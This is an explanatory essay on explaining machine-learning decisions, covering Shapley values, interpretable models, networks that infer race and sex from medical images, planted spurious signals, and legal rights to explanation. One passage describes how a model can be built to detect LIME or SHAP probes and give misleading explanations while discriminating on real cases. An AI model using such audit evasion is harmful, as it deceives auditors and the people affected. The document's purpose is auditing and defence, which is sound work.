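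The choice between independent replacement and conditioning affects how long an explanation takes to compute, as well as what it means. For a single decision tree and a real dataset with correlated features, computing the explanation takes polynomial time with independent replacement but is NP-hard with conditioning.

How hard a neural network is to explain depends partly on its shape. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied networks whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or +1. Computing exact Shapley values with independent replacement remains hard for these networks even when the number of layers is fixed, but takes polynomial time when the width of the layers is fixed. Shapley values can therefore be easier to compute for a deep, narrow network than for a shallow, wide one.

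These results all concern exact values, but estimates from random samples are often good enough. If a model's output lies between 0 and 1, then by a standard bound on sampling error, about 74,000 random draws of a feature order and a reference case give a 95% chance of being within 0.01 of a feature's exact Shapley value under independent replacement. This number is the same whether the model has ten features or ten thousand. The difficulty of computing exact values is therefore a fairly weak objection to Shapley values.

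Relying on samples is a more serious problem for sufficient reasons, because a sufficient reason must hold without exception. If 74,000 random applicants with the same income and debt ratio are all refused, exceptions are probably rare, but sampling can't rule them out.

### Models that are their own explanation

A bank could avoid both limits by using a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this case in a 2019 paper whose title begins *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation is wrong about some cases. Rao's theorem supports this, since a perfect explanation is at least as long as the shortest description of the model. Where a small readable model is as accurate as the black box, the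 model is its own complete explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe it.

Having many equally accurate models for a task makes importance rankings unstable, but the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable. Only experiments can show whether a readable one exists.

For tabular data, where each column already means something, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models, with one curve per feature, remain competitive with neural networks, particularly on small datasets. Single decision trees do less well, as they tend to fit accidents of the training data and become large and cumbersome when there are many features. Boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, so a readable model that matches a neural network may still perform worse than the best black box.

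*XNNTab* (2025) makes this more direct comparison by testing a neural network designed for readability against XGBoost, the boosting program from the retraining experiments. The readable network matched XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on three others. It beat the simpler readable models on every dataset but one, where it matched logistic regression. The simplest models, which are the easiest to read, were therefore usually somewhat less accurate.

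Which readable model to choose depends on the task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen readable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. When the task was to predict a number, two methods dominated: explainable boosting machines, which build additive models by boosting, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. One could largely predict the ranking from the characteristics of the dataset, whereas classification was less predictable. Methods that explicitly look for a sparse structure, such as the smallest good tree, took significantly longer to train. The computing cost of explanation doesn't disappear in such cases, but the bank pays it once, before the first applicant arrives. (A ranking of readable methods can't tell the bank how much accuracy it would gain from a black box.)

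Research continues on readable models that are more flexible, and *BAM* (2026), for example, uses additive models that include terms for pairs of features. Each addition improves the fit but adds more to read. An additive model with 30 features has 30 curves for single features but 435 possible pairs, and a decision tree 20 questions deep can have over a million endings.

Models can therefore be "readable" to different degrees. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls a model fathomable if a person can grasp the whole model and work through every calculation in reasonable time, and intelligible if a person can only inspect it part by part. The loan formula is fathomable, while a long list of rules is at best intelligible. Reading a model doesn't answer every question about it. The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even for a decision tree, and the coefficients of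 a linear model with correlated features can change from one training sample to the next.

### Concepts in place of pixels

Unlike the columns of a table, the pixels of an image mean little individually, and a formula containing a million of them would be too long to be useful. Concept-based models try to compute meaningful variables from the pixels. A model for knee X-rays, for instance, might first estimate findings that a radiologist would name, such as a narrowed joint space, and then calculate the diagnosis from those findings alone. A doctor can read the last step, correct a finding that looks wrong and see whether the diagnosis changes.

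Only that last step is readable. A neural network still turns pixels into findings, and every limit on explaining networks applies to it. Experts also have to spend time labeling training images with the findings.

The names of the findings can mislead too. Suppose the network scores joint narrowing from 0 to 1, and the last step diagnoses disease when the score is 0.80 or above. Suppose also that a hospital's mark on the X-ray predicts disease in the training data. If both steps are trained together to get the diagnosis right, the network may learn to score a narrowed joint at 0.81 when the mark is there and 0.79 when it isn't. The doctor sees a sensible rule about joints, but the mark decides the diagnosis in these cases.

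Rounding each finding to yes or no would remove this signal, since 0.81 and 0.79 both become "yes", but it would also discard information about how narrow the joint is. The incentive to encode extra information in the scores is greatest when the list of findings omits something that matters, because a model restricted to that list would be less accurate. The designers can add more findings, but then they need more labels and the doctor has more to read.

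XNNTab instead uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents internal activity as a large set of components, only a few of which are active at once. This doesn't require labels in advance, but someone then has to work out what each component means, and an explanation that uses the components is only as good as those interpretations.

### When an incomplete explanation is enough

Zerilli argues that an explanation can be good without a complete one behind it. The argument concerns people who want to know whether a decision was justified, for example because they plan to appeal. People usually justify a decision by citing beliefs and aims. A judge might have given a light sentence, for instance, because the judge wanted to rehabilitate the offender and believed that the offender was remorseful. Nobody asks for a description of the judge's neurons. Zerilli classes both humans and deep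 networks as systems whose detailed workings people can't follow.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. One can use physics, use knowledge of how the thing is designed, or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. His favourite example is a chess computer. Working out its next move from its circuits would be hopeless, but anyone who knows the rules and assumes that it wants to win can predict its moves fairly well.

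Zerilli claims that an explanation of an automated decision is often good enough for judging whether the decision was justified if it is framed roughly in terms of beliefs and desires and tracks how the system behaves. The explanation needn't be complete or describe the actual calculation.

The tracking condition matters most, because without it any plausible story would count as a faithful explanation. The explanation "the bank refused you because it considers your debts too high for your income" leaves out employment, the weights and the threshold. But within the range of values the form accepts, it gives a sufficient reason, so everyone else with the same income and debt ratio is also refused. The applicant can also test it, since with a debt ratio of 16 the score reaches 30 and the bank approves the loan. If the form accepted ten years of employment, the explanation would no longer track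 the model, because an applicant with the same income and debts could then be approved. An attribution score alone often fails this condition, because it may not show which way the output moves when a feature changes.

Rudin's side can reply that low standards for judges are a poor reason for low standards for software. A court can question a judge, and it can replace a black box with a readable model, which it can't do with a judge's brain. This reply is convincing where an equally accurate readable model exists. Where none exists, the options are an incomplete explanation, a less accurate model, or not automating the decision. Zerilli's conditions are a sensible test of whether the incomplete explanation is good enough.

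Zerilli limits the claim to justification and accepts that some situations call for deeper explanations. Repairing a model is probably one of them. Someone using the explanation "the model thinks the joint is narrowed" might correctly predict nearly every diagnosis at the hospital that supplied the training data, even if the model relies partly on the hospital's mark. An engineer investigating why the same model fails at another hospital needs to know about the mark.

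## Patterns that people do not recognise or suspect

An engineer who suspects that a knee model relies on a hospital's mark knows what to look for. But a model can also rely on a pattern that has no name, or on something ordinary that nobody thought to check. An explanation can then highlight the right pixels without helping the reader understand what the model is using.

### Where, but not what

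Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* that a heatmap shows where an important feature is, but usually not its texture, shape or size.

Suppose two pixels have brightness $a$ and $b$. A model that outputs $a + b$ responds to their overall brightness, while one that outputs $a - b$ responds to the contrast between them. Gradient heatmaps often show only the size of each slope, not its sign. Every slope here has size 1, so the two models get identical heatmaps. Showing the signs would distinguish them, but a real X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels, and nobody can recognise a texture from a map of that many plus and minus signs.

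*GANterfactual*, a study of explanations for people without medical training, reports the same problem with a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network's decisions depended heavily on how cloudy the lungs looked in certain places. Healthy lungs are clear where infected lungs are cloudy, so heatmaps from LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation mostly marked those places without showing how cloudy they were. When participants predicted the network's decisions on 12 images, those who had seen X-rays altered to look more or less cloudy did significantly better than those who had seen heatmaps.

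These participants could see cloudiness once someone showed it to them. The more worrying possibility is a pattern that nobody could see or describe. As an argument, the worry looks like this:

1. An explanation has to use concepts that its reader has.
2. Some models rely on patterns for which their readers have no concept.
3. So for those models, naming the important parts of the input doesn't explain how the model uses them.

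The first premise is too strict, because people can learn concepts from an explanation. Someone who has never heard of the peripapillary area can learn in one sentence that it is the ring of retina around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A safer version requires only that the reader has the concept or can learn it. The argument then needs a stronger second premise, that models rely on patterns that readers can't learn to recognise or that nobody can isolate well enough to teach. Whether models do this is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence comes from X-rays.

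### Race in medical scans

Radiologists widely believe that they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Their three largest collections hold about 680,000 chest X-rays from 209,000 patients.

AUC measures how well the networks identified patients' race. For Black patients, it is the chance that a network rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The networks reached 0.97 to 0.99 on new X-rays from the collection they were trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from the other two collections, so the result doesn't depend on one hospital's practices. Other networks reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans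 and 0.81 on mammograms.

The obvious explanation is that the networks picked up something else that differs between the groups, such as body build or disease. Gichoya and colleagues tested how well these candidates predict race without the image:

| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
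| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest pixels dimmed, to hide dense bone | 0.94–0.96 |

None of the candidates comes close to the full X-ray, and dimming the bone makes little difference, although some bone may have stayed visible. The networks also did about as well on X-rays in which doctors had found nothing wrong. However, a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group reached only 0.75. Disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest, or balancing the groups may have left fewer images to train on.

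Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the images to find out where the signal was. Filtering out the fine detail reduced accuracy only once the images were badly blurred. Filtering out the broad shapes left accuracy high even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. When they reduced the resolution, AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 × 4. When they covered the regions that heatmaps had marked as important, AUC fell but remained at least 0.67.

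The researchers also cut each X-ray into nine squares. According to *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study, removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, about the same as with the full image. A network that saw only one square from the top row reached 0.87 or 0.88. The middle square of the bottom row was the least useful, with an AUC of 0.60 on its own.

For the tests with filters and squares, the researchers trained a new network on each kind of damaged image. The results show that information about race is present almost everywhere in an X-ray, but not that the original network used all of it. They also explain why heatmaps did not help, since a heatmap cannot single out one region when nearly every region is enough by itself to identify race.

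This is good evidence that experts have no concept for what the networks detect, but weaker evidence that the networks detect a single strange, unnamed pattern. Gichoya and colleagues accept that many features together could be partly responsible, and a rough calculation shows how this might work. Suppose a signal follows bell curves of equal width in two groups. An AUC of 0.55, like that of body mass index, means the centres of the curves are 0.18 standard deviations apart, while an AUC of 0.97 requires a gap of 2.66. Combining $n$ independent signals of equal strength multiplies the gap by $\sqrt{n}$, so about 220 signals as weak as body mass index would be enough. Each might have an ordinary name. The explanation would then fail because it was too long to take in, not because anyone lacked a concept.

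### Containing a pattern and using it

Medical models are rarely built to predict race, so it matters more whether a network trained to detect disease also uses race. In *Reading Race*, Gichoya and colleagues took such a network, froze every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer to predict race. This gave AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. They concluded that disease models are likely to pick up cues to race and use them in their decisions.

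Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, show that being able to recover race from a network's features doesn't prove that the network uses race to detect disease. Suppose the frozen part of a network produces two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The disease score is $x_1 + x_2$, and $x_1 - x_2$ indicates the patient's race. A new last layer can then recover race perfectly, but the disease score doesn't use race, because changing the difference without changing the sum has no effect on the score.

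They repeated the test on several networks. With a real disease model, the AUC for race was 0.78 to 0.80. With a network trained on everyday photographs and no X-rays, it was 0.77 to 0.79. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. A high score on this test is therefore very weak evidence of what a disease model has learned.

Glocker and colleagues looked for signs that the network's disease predictions used race by comparing how its internal activity varied with disease and with race. They found no strong evidence of this, but some statistical tests suggested a link, and they warn that their method can miss weak ones. The models also detected fluid around the lungs less well in Black patients in one of the two datasets, even after the researchers corrected for differences in age and in how common the condition was. Unequal accuracy is a reason to investigate, but it can have causes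 other than the use of race, such as past misdiagnoses in the training labels.

If features learned from everyday photographs can predict race fairly well, as in this experiment, part of the signal probably lies in general properties of the image rather than in an obscure anatomical detail. Average brightness alone does not explain the result, though, since Gichoya and colleagues got an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, from average pixel values.

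### Generating the difference

Changing the image and watching the output is a more direct way to find out what a network responds to. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 paper on retinal scans, describes counterfactual images as artificial pictures with minimal, realistic and meaningful changes that switch a classifier's decision. Such an image explains a decision in the same way as telling a loan applicant what would have led to approval.

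One picture can contain several changes at once, and a viewer may notice only the most striking. Lang and colleagues designed their method to separate them:

1. Train a classifier, and continue only if it is accurate enough to have learned something.
2. Train an image generator to reproduce each picture in a way that also preserves the classifier's output. This pushes the generator to represent the details that matter to the classifier.
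3. Turn each of the generator's internal settings up and down, and keep those that most often move the classifier's output by more than 0.15.
4. Show the altered pictures to a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists, who try to name what changed and suggest why it might be informative.

Lang and colleagues applied this to eight tasks, including predicting race from chest X-rays. Many of the changes matched known medical signs, such as an enlarged heart, but others had nothing to do with the body. Underexposed X-rays were associated with predictions of abnormality, and eye makeup with predictions of low haemoglobin. The panel includes social scientists because a doctor might otherwise mistake a difference in people's circumstances or care for a biological one.

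The underexposure result matters for the question of how networks predict race because it shows that a network can respond to how an image was taken. Gichoya and colleagues partly checked for this by using images from only one type of equipment or one hospital, and their networks still predicted race. But staff can use different settings for different patients on the same machine, so these checks don't rule out that the settings contribute. In 2023, Glocker and colleagues still described the mechanism as unknown.

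So the second premise holds in a limited form. People could not name what the networks used, but the evidence doesn't show that naming it is impossible.

### Sex in retinal photographs

In another case, researchers were able to describe part of the signal. Eye doctors can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, report that Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.8 million such photographs, and it predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. Its heatmaps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of the samples and the blood vessels in 71%, but didn't show how these differed between men and women.

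Delavari and colleagues used explanation tools to find hypotheses to test. They trained networks on a few thousand photographs, and the best network reached AUCs of 0.68 and 0.79 on two test sets. They then took a simpler, slightly less accurate network, because its pictures were easier to interpret, and used it to produce heatmaps. They also altered photographs to push this network's output towards "male" or "female". Pushing towards "male" added thick vessels and a dark ring around the optic disc.

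From these pictures, the researchers derived 14 things to measure, such as the area of the disc and the number of branches in the vessels. With 14 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 51%. They therefore used 100 new images to narrow the list and another 400 to check what was left.

Nine measurements differed between men and women in the first 100 images, and five of those differences appeared again in the next 400. Men had a darker ring around the disc, more branches and branching points, a greater total length of vessels, and more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina. A larger optic disc had looked like one of the clearer differences in the first set but did not appear in the second. The difference in the number of branches shrank from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27. Without the second set, the researchers would have reported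 several differences that weren't there and exaggerated the rest.

The five differences are small, between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. If they were independent, the same bell-curve calculation as before would give an AUC of about 0.65 for all five together. The true figure is probably lower because the vessel measurements overlap. Most of what allows a network to reach 0.97 is therefore still unidentified. The statistical evidence is also not very strong, because the 400 images came from 297 people, so some people count twice, and two of the five results only just passed the 5% threshold.

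Delavari and colleagues measured differences between men's and women's eyes, but a real difference could still play no part in the network's calculation. Their argument that the network must use these differences because the hypotheses came from it is therefore premature. To test whether the network uses the dark ring, someone would have to lighten it, leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes. Lang and colleagues used a method close to this and also found previously unknown sex differences in the retina.

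Researchers made much more progress here than on race, probably mainly because the heatmaps highlighted parts of the eye that already had names and that software could measure. The altered photographs then suggested which way each measurement should differ between the sexes. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, a network was right about 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp vision, which suggests that the fovea matters to the prediction. In the work on race, damaging one region of a chest X-ray made little difference, so it gave no similar clue.

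Explanation tools weren't strictly necessary, however. Delavari and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Yamashita and colleagues compared about 40 measurements chosen from clinical knowledge. Together, these identified a patient's sex 77.9% of the time, but the study didn't correct for running so many tests, so some of the differences between the sexes may be due to chance.

Doctors also haven't learned to see the few differences that have names. *Evolution of Oculomics*, a review from January 2026, still lists age and sex among the things that networks can infer from retinal scans but human experts can't.

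### Planted signals

The signal that auditors need to find may be easy to understand, but they don't know in advance what it is. In one case, a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner, which is a simple concept but not an object in the picture that a heatmap could outline.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, so that they would know what a correct explanation should reveal. In one version of the hand data, they pasted a hospital tag onto the X-rays of all children who hadn't reached puberty. In other versions, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background.

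To confirm that a network relied on the signal, researchers added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images switched to the class linked to it. With normal networks, trained without the signal, less than 10% switched.

They then compared heatmaps using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. These are the results for hand X-rays that contain the signal:

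| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, against an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Network that relies on the blur, against an ideal map marking only the blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

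The heatmaps found the tag fairly well, but they also tended to mark it when the network didn't use it. They largely missed the blur even though the test images contained it. A bright patch over the tag would give an auditor some reason to suspect that the network used it, but not proof. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also did poorly in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests on spurious features.

### Heatmaps of random networks

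Guided backpropagation scores best at finding the tag but worst on false alarms. This may be because its heatmaps depend little on the network's weights. In the randomisation test, they barely changed when researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues describe several studies which found that the heatmaps from a whole family of such methods hardly depend on the weights of the higher layers, where the network combines details into a decision.

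Guided backpropagation works backwards from the output and, at each layer, passes on only positive signals. The result tends to look like a sketch of the edges in the image. A hospital tag has sharp edges, so a method that mostly traces edges will mark it whether or not the network uses it. A blurred background has few edges, which would fit the score of 0.13. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results.

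The randomisation test doesn't reliably show whether a heatmap is correct. A heatmap of pure noise passes because it changes completely every time, and a correct heatmap can fail. For example, if an image is black except for one white pixel, multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the weights are. The heatmap therefore marks the same spot for a trained network and a random one. For a linear model, it is correct both times relative to a black image, because only the white pixel differs from that reference.

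A random network also keeps a good deal of information about its input, and Glocker and colleagues were able to predict race using one. If the test randomises only the top layers, the lower ones still work as before. Some similarity between the heatmaps is therefore expected, and the test provides no threshold for how much is too much. It is best used to reject methods whose heatmaps barely change, and only on images that contain more than one thing a heatmap could highlight.

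### What people notice and what the heatmaps contain

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Only some participants knew that spurious signals were a possibility. Depending on their group, participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. A control group saw only the predictions.

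Without an explanation, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted signal was 4. Among people who didn't know about the signals, the median was 3 with each kind of explanation. Only people who knew about the signals and saw TCAV results rejected the classifier, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the signal is unknown.

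That is a fair summary for an auditor who has to approve or reject a model, but the explanations had some use. Uninformed participants who saw heatmaps or TCAV results gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 and a normal one a median of 4. They were more hesitant about the faulty classifier, but not enough to reject it.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested instead whether explanations contain any information about a network's reliance on a planted signal. They trained 100 networks that relied on such a signal and 100 that didn't, using computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. The signal was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. They then used 70 networks from each group to train a separate classifier to tell, from a single explanation, which group its network came from. They tested the classifier on the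 other 30 networks in each group, where guessing would be right half the time.

The classifier was right for 72% to 83% of the Integrated Gradients heatmaps on one dataset, depending on the signal, and for at least 98% on the other. It did nearly as well on the second dataset when the image didn't contain the signal and belonged to an unrelated class, although a person looking at those heatmaps would see nothing unusual.

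This partly contradicts Adebayo and colleagues, since the heatmaps of faulty networks do differ from those of normal ones. But the title of Cardozo and colleagues' paper refers to detecting unknown spurious correlations, and the experiment doesn't quite show this. For each signal, they trained the detector on 70 networks with that same signal planted in them. An auditor who could build such a training set would already know what to look for. It would be more convincing to train the detector on squares and test whether it can recognise networks that rely on stripes. For now, Cardozo and colleagues have shown that the heatmaps contain useful information, and that people need some new way of extracting it.

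Text, like images, can contain patterns that readers don't recognise, even when they understand every word. The word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier was easy to recognise as irrelevant once LIME had highlighted it, but a pattern needn't be a word. Suppose a filter blocks any message of more than 100 words, and it blocks one of 150. Removing a single word changes nothing, so a method that deletes words one at a time gives each of them zero. The Shapley value, with an empty message as the reference, gives each word 1/150. Neither result reveals that length was the reason, and a reader could easily conclude that the filter had weighed every word. Adebayo and colleagues cite experiments by Bastings and colleagues, who planted signals in text and found that how well an attribution method works depends on the task, the signal and the dataset, so a method that finds one kind of shortcut may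 miss another.

### Finding something to suspect

The heatmaps were most useful when the auditor already suspected a particular signal. In that case, a better check is to add the signal to other images and count how many predictions switch. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to confirm that their networks relied on the planted signals. It works for blur as well as for tags, and it measures how much the signal matters.

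Auditors lack a list of patterns to suspect. One way to produce such a list is to have software cut images into segments and treat each segment as a possible concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this, the software picked out the hospital tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The image generator that Lang and colleagues use is more promising because it isn't limited to objects with outlines. It revealed underexposure and eye makeup without anyone naming them first. However, it can only vary what it has learned to generate, and it produces pairs of pictures without labels, so a person still has to compare two pictures of an eye and recognise, for example, that the difference is mascara.

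## Secrecy, manipulation and the legal duty to explain

Auditors can miss a planted signal even when everyone wants them to find it. A bank explaining its own refusals may not want its model understood, because it may fear that competitors will copy the model, that applicants will game it, or that a court will find it discriminatory. Such secrecy is a practical obstacle, since someone with the bank's own access could get past it.

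### Choosing among true explanations

A bank can mislead people without lying. Compared with the average past applicant, the refused applicant lost 10 points for income, 5 for debt ratio and 4 for employment. Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with people who narrowly qualified for a loan, who average an income of 43, a debt ratio of 22 and 5 years of employment, for a score of 31. The applicant is then 3 points behind on income, 8 on debt ratio and 4 on employment. If the bank gives the two largest losses as its reasons, it will accurately cite income and debt ratio using the first comparison, or debt ratio and employment using the second. A bank that expects complaints about how it treats parents returning to work could use the first comparison and never mention employment to this applicant. Explanation methods also disagree with one another, which gives the bank more versions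 to choose from.

Counterfactuals leave just as much room for manipulation. Suppose another bank refuses anyone who has a debt ratio above 28 and lives in one of a few postcodes, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. The bank can truthfully tell a resident with a ratio of 30 that a ratio of 28 would have secured the loan, but so would an address outside those postcodes. An innocuous explanation of one decision doesn't prove that the model is fair, because it can also be true of a discriminatory model.

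Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, give the example of a judge who justifies harsh sentences for Black defendants by their lack of remorse but never applies that reason to white defendants. Lack of remorse might be an acceptable reason in each case alone, so the discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares cases.

### Models built to fool the software

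An outsider who doesn't trust the bank's choice of method could insist on a standard one, such as LIME or SHAP. But both run the model on altered records, and the model's owner can design it to treat those records differently from real ones.

Suppose a loan form has columns for income, yearly debt payments and debt ratio, which is calculated from the other two. A dishonest bank could build a model that decides by postcode when the three numbers agree and by income when they don't. Records whose numbers agree are probably real applications, while the rest probably come from explanation software. A version of LIME that alters each column separately will generate records whose numbers almost never agree. It will then report that income matters, even though the model decides every real application by postcode.

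Shapley values with independent replacement are harder to manipulate. If the software fills all the absent columns from a single past case, the three linked numbers still agree whenever they all come from the applicant or all from the past case. When columns are added in random order, postcode comes before all three linked columns or after all three half the time, so it keeps half the credit it should get. With $k$ linked columns, it keeps $2/(k+1)$ of that credit, or only a tenth for 19 columns.

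Slack and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack in 2020 on real datasets, including records of criminal defendants. Their classifiers discriminated by race on real cases, but LIME and SHAP produced innocuous explanations of the decisions.

### What an auditor needs

An applicant who sees only one decision and one explanation can check very little. Babic and Cohen describe a man whose date turns him down for being under six feet tall. A month later he finds that the same person is seriously dating someone who is 5′8″. If he hadn't happened to see this second case, he wouldn't have discovered that the explanation was false. Most loan applicants never see a second case.

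An auditor who can run the model has a much better test, which is to take real applications, change only the postcode and count how many decisions change. This exposes both dishonest banks. The model that looks for altered records treats the changed applications as real because their linked columns still agree. The auditor doesn't need to trust any explanation, but changing one column at a time can miss features that matter only in combination.

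The bank could still give the auditor a different model from the one it uses on customers. To detect this, the auditor needs the bank's records of past applications and decisions, and must be the one who chooses which to check. If 1% of the recorded decisions differ from what the audited model would have decided, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the records are genuine, and confirming that may require inspecting the bank's systems or asking customers what decisions they received.

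### A refusal over ten euros a month

European courts have had to decide how much of this access a person can demand. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU Court of Justice, concerns a woman whom the court calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. Yet the information the agency gave CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The agency also said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

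A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify this information. She could recalculate her own score with the formula, and other people's scores would help show whether the agency used that formula. But those scores are other people's personal data, and the agency regarded further disclosure as a threat to its trade secrets.

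Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU interpreted "automated decision" broadly in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under that ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone.

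In CK's case, the CJEU held that a person has a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and complexity is no excuse for failing to give one. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The agency also has to explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it gave CK.

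The judgment therefore separates what a person needs to understand a decision from what an expert needs to check it. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests case by case. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. CK may still have to rely on a judge to check information she never sees.

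The GDPR right covers three of the four "why" questions. CK must be able to learn which of her data the agency used and, at least in outline, how it used them. The CJEU added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The right doesn't cover why training produced such a model.

The bank can easily give all three answers for its loan formula. A bank with a large neural network can list the data it enters and rerun the model with changed values, but no known method reliably gives a short, faithful account of the whole procedure. Under the CJEU's suggestion, such a bank could plausibly comply by answering the counterfactual question instead. However, it could still choose which changes to report. In the postcode example, it could report only the effect of changing the debt ratio, although it would also have to disclose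 that it had used the postcode.

The legal process is also slow. An Austrian federal court ruled for CK in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so. The CJEU gave its answer more than five years later, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* can also apply when a person makes the final decision with the help of a model. It covers most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. People have a right to an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must then clearly explain the system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't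 already provide it.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays to technical standards and national oversight arrangements. The amended timetable, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. For credit assessment and similar uses, these rules start on 2 December 2027.

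Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their dates, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, a bank could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027, because no rule classifying its credit model as high-risk applies until then.

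Some models may stay outside Article 86 for longer. Under Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private bank could therefore keep an old credit model outside Article 86 by not changing its design. It's less clear whether retraining the same design on new data would count as a significant change.

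Article 86 is mainly about how people used the model's output, such as whether a loan officer followed the score automatically or weighed it against other evidence. The bank can explain this from its own procedures and records, without any explanation method. Explaining the "main elements" of the decision seems closest to explaining which features mattered, but the Act doesn't define the term. A bank that bought its model may depend on the supplier for this part of the explanation.

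### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to request them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the required score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

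This duty concerns which features counted against the applicant. The commentary accepts several ways of choosing those features, including comparing the applicant with the average for all applicants or with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. In the loan example, these two comparisons gave different pairs of reasons, and either pair would be acceptable. The calculation is exact for a model that adds up points, but if the model's features interact, their order also depends on the attribution method and its settings.

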